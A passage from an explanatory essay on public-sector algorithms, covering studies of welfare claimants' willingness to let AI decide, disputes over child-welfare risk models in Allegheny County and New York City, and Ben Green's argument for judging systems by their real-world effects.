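| How much less willing claimants were to use AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Non-claimants' overestimate of claimants' willingness | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Claimants' underestimate of non-claimants' willingness | 4.8 points | 0.9 points |

The British claimants predicted the other group well, since their error of 0.9 points could easily be chance. The non-claimants predicted poorly, even with money at stake. In the American study, their error was about as large as the real difference between the groups. If claimants averaged 35, for example, non-claimants would average about 41 and guess about 41 for claimants. They seem to have assumed that claimants wanted roughly what they wanted themselves.

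These differences are small on a 100-point scale, and many claimants were happier with AI than many non-claimants. But a city that relied on average opinion would still lean towards the view of non-claimants, who make up most of its residents. The British study also found no good evidence that people guessed more accurately if they knew a claimant, had claimed another benefit or expected to claim soon. This suggests that better stand-ins may be hard to find, although the study did not test welfare advocates or caseworkers, who know claimants' lives much better than an acquaintance does.

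In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared almost as much about accuracy as other people did, but only about half as much about speed. Non-claimants who answered on claimants' behalf overestimated how much claimants cared about speed. Officials who automate decisions to spare claimants a long wait may therefore also overestimate how much claimants value a faster decision.

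The Max Planck Society's press release *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes the result as an overestimate of claimants' trust in AI. The questions measured willingness to let AI decide, which is related to trust but not the same. The release also reports that a right of appeal to a human slightly increased trust, whereas the paper found no significant effect on people's preferences. Most of the answers date from 2022, before AI chatbots were common, so willingness may have changed since. People without internet access could not take part. Dong and colleagues conclude that governments should involve claimants directly. This follows from the results if claimants' views matter, but the study did not test whether involving them produces a better system.

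### Child-neglect screening and the right to refuse

Several American child-welfare agencies use risk models to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, or how to investigate them. Agencies rarely observe abuse directly, so the models use family details and past government records to predict a proxy for it. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, was one of the first to use such a model. Erin Dalton, who ran its human services department, argued that workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", according to a 2022 Associated Press report republished by the Pulitzer Center.

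In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked people with experience of the system whether agencies should use predictive models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 participants, mostly child-welfare workers and parents whom agencies had investigated, and some were both. The researchers worked independently of any agency, explained how the models operate, and asked participants to describe an ideal system for protecting children before asking them for designs.

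Of the 32 people who answered a survey question about current models, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Parents and workers both feared that the models would increase monitoring of poor and Black families without giving them more help. After one mother called a domestic violence hotline, the agency investigated her and removed her child.

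Participants suggested using the data to assess the agency instead of families. A former foster child who now ran a private agency said that the system had failed six times to help a family with six past cases. Others wanted a tool to advise teachers and other professionals, who are legally required to report suspected neglect, when a family needed a service rather than a report. Many of their ideas needed little or no technology, such as smaller caseloads, better training, team decisions, changes to the law, and direct payments to families.

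Participants disagreed about what to do with the models and the agencies. Some thought a model could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way. One parent wanted to reform the agencies but abolish the models, while two workers wanted to abolish the agencies but keep the tools. Many participants opposed using postcodes and demographic data, though the researchers acknowledge that other work recommends using demographic data to reduce disparities.

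The workshops are good evidence that people would have chosen differently if given the choice. They are weaker evidence of how common those views are, because the researchers recruited through contacts and found 13 participants through an organisation for affected parents. Only one participant had grown up in foster care, and nobody under 18 took part. Children whom an agency fails to protect are also affected by its decisions, and their interests may conflict with their parents'. Stapleton and colleagues also acknowledge that their independence let them ask whether the models should exist but gave agencies no reason to act on the answer.

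New York City shows what can happen when the people affected by an algorithm are not consulted. According to the city's 2021 list of algorithmic tools, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS) began using a model in May 2018 to predict severe harm to children. The list describes the model as a way to choose cases for a quality assurance unit with limited capacity. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reported that a family's neighbourhood, age and mental health could lead to closer scrutiny of its case. Brooklyn Defender Services, whose lawyers represent parents, said that nothing the city had disclosed in their cases even hinted at the tool.

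The dispute continued in 2026. New York State Senate (2026), a report on a legislative hearing, includes testimony about how the tool was trained. In August, Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) reported that the agency now had six algorithms. It criticised the original one for using 279 variables, including whether a parent was abused as a child, how the family manages money, and earlier investigations that found nothing. Being investigated can therefore count as a reason for more scrutiny. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote in 2025 that ACS investigates Black families at seven times the rate of white families, so counting past investigations is likely to affect Black families more often. Families can also enter the records by seeking help. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* describes parents who were investigated after seeking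 help for domestic violence or signs of postnatal depression.

ACS replies that the algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review and do not make final decisions. Its internal audit found that the original model's results varied substantially between racial and ethnic groups, which the agency attributed partly to real differences between the groups.

The first defence has some merit. Suppose 100 of 10,000 families under investigation have a child who will come to severe harm, and reviewers have time for 1,000 cases. If they choose at random, they will reach about ten of the 100. With a model that identifies half of the 100, they will reach 50, which could save lives, but they will also review 950 other families unnecessarily. Most parents might accept a review in which a senior colleague rereads the file, but many would not accept more home visits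 and questions to their children. Defector notes that the city's disclosures do not explain in detail how caseworkers use the algorithms, so the public cannot tell which kind of review is closer to what happens. Rotterdam's model was also used only to select people for investigation, and the investigations themselves did harm.

Parents in New York had little chance to refuse a system they had not heard of. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers learned of a planned algorithm that would have rated children's risk of involvement with the juvenile justice system, and they organised and blocked it. Like Stop LAPD Spying in Los Angeles, they campaigned from outside the design process. A city that wants residents to be able to refuse a system without a campaign would have to ask them before it signs a contract and agree in advance that they can say no. It would also have to say what happens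 after a refusal, because reports of neglect will keep arriving and someone will still have to decide which ones to investigate.

### Judging a system by what it does

Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues in his 2026 book *Algorithmic Realism* that data scientists, who usually rely on measures such as accuracy and fairness scores, should judge an algorithm by its effects in the real world. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed him about an early project that led him to this view. Green's team built a model to help Memphis decide which run-down properties to buy, repair or demolish. The website the team handed over soon stopped working because the city could not maintain it, and the city lacked the money to act on the predictions anyway.

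In the interview, Green criticizes technical measures and does not contrast his approach with participation. His standard is still a useful alternative to the idea that a system is acceptable if the right people controlled its design. Residents could have led every stage of the Memphis project and still ended up with the same broken website, and the researchers in Indiana designed a good food-sharing rule without holding a vote. But residents might have asked early on who would pay for the repairs, and participation should catch mistakes like building a model that nobody can act on.

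Very little is known about whether participation catches such mistakes, reduces the number of people a city wrongly flags or helps more residents get a service. Saxena and colleagues, who include one of the Pittsburgh researchers and a member of San Diego's TRUST SD coalition, write that there is "limited evidence" that participatory design leads to responsible AI. They have good reason to want it to work, which makes the admission more convincing. Delgado and colleagues classified how projects involved people, not how well the finished systems performed. Stapleton and colleagues recorded opinions about models, and Dong and colleagues used imaginary models. None of them compared a public system designed with residents to a similar one designed without them.

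Birhane and colleagues offer a reason for the gap. Many of the benefits they expect, such as confidence, knowledge and social ties, develop slowly and are hard to count, so a simple cost-benefit calculation could make worthwhile participation look wasteful. That is plausible, but wrongly flagged claimants and delayed repairs are not hard to count. A city with 20 districts could let residents help set inspection priorities in ten chosen at random and leave the other ten to officials. After a year, it could compare how long serious problems lasted and how many inspections found nothing in each group. It would also need to look for unreported problems in both groups, because participation might encourage more people to complain and make their districts seem to be getting worse.

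Some supporters of participation would not wait for evidence that it improves outcomes, because they think people have a right to a say in decisions about their own lives. Delgado and colleagues distinguish this reason from the hope of better outcomes, and evidence about outcomes cannot settle whether people have that right. A standard based on effects also leaves open who decides which effects count. A child-welfare agency might count the deaths it prevented, while parents might count needless investigations and children taken from home.
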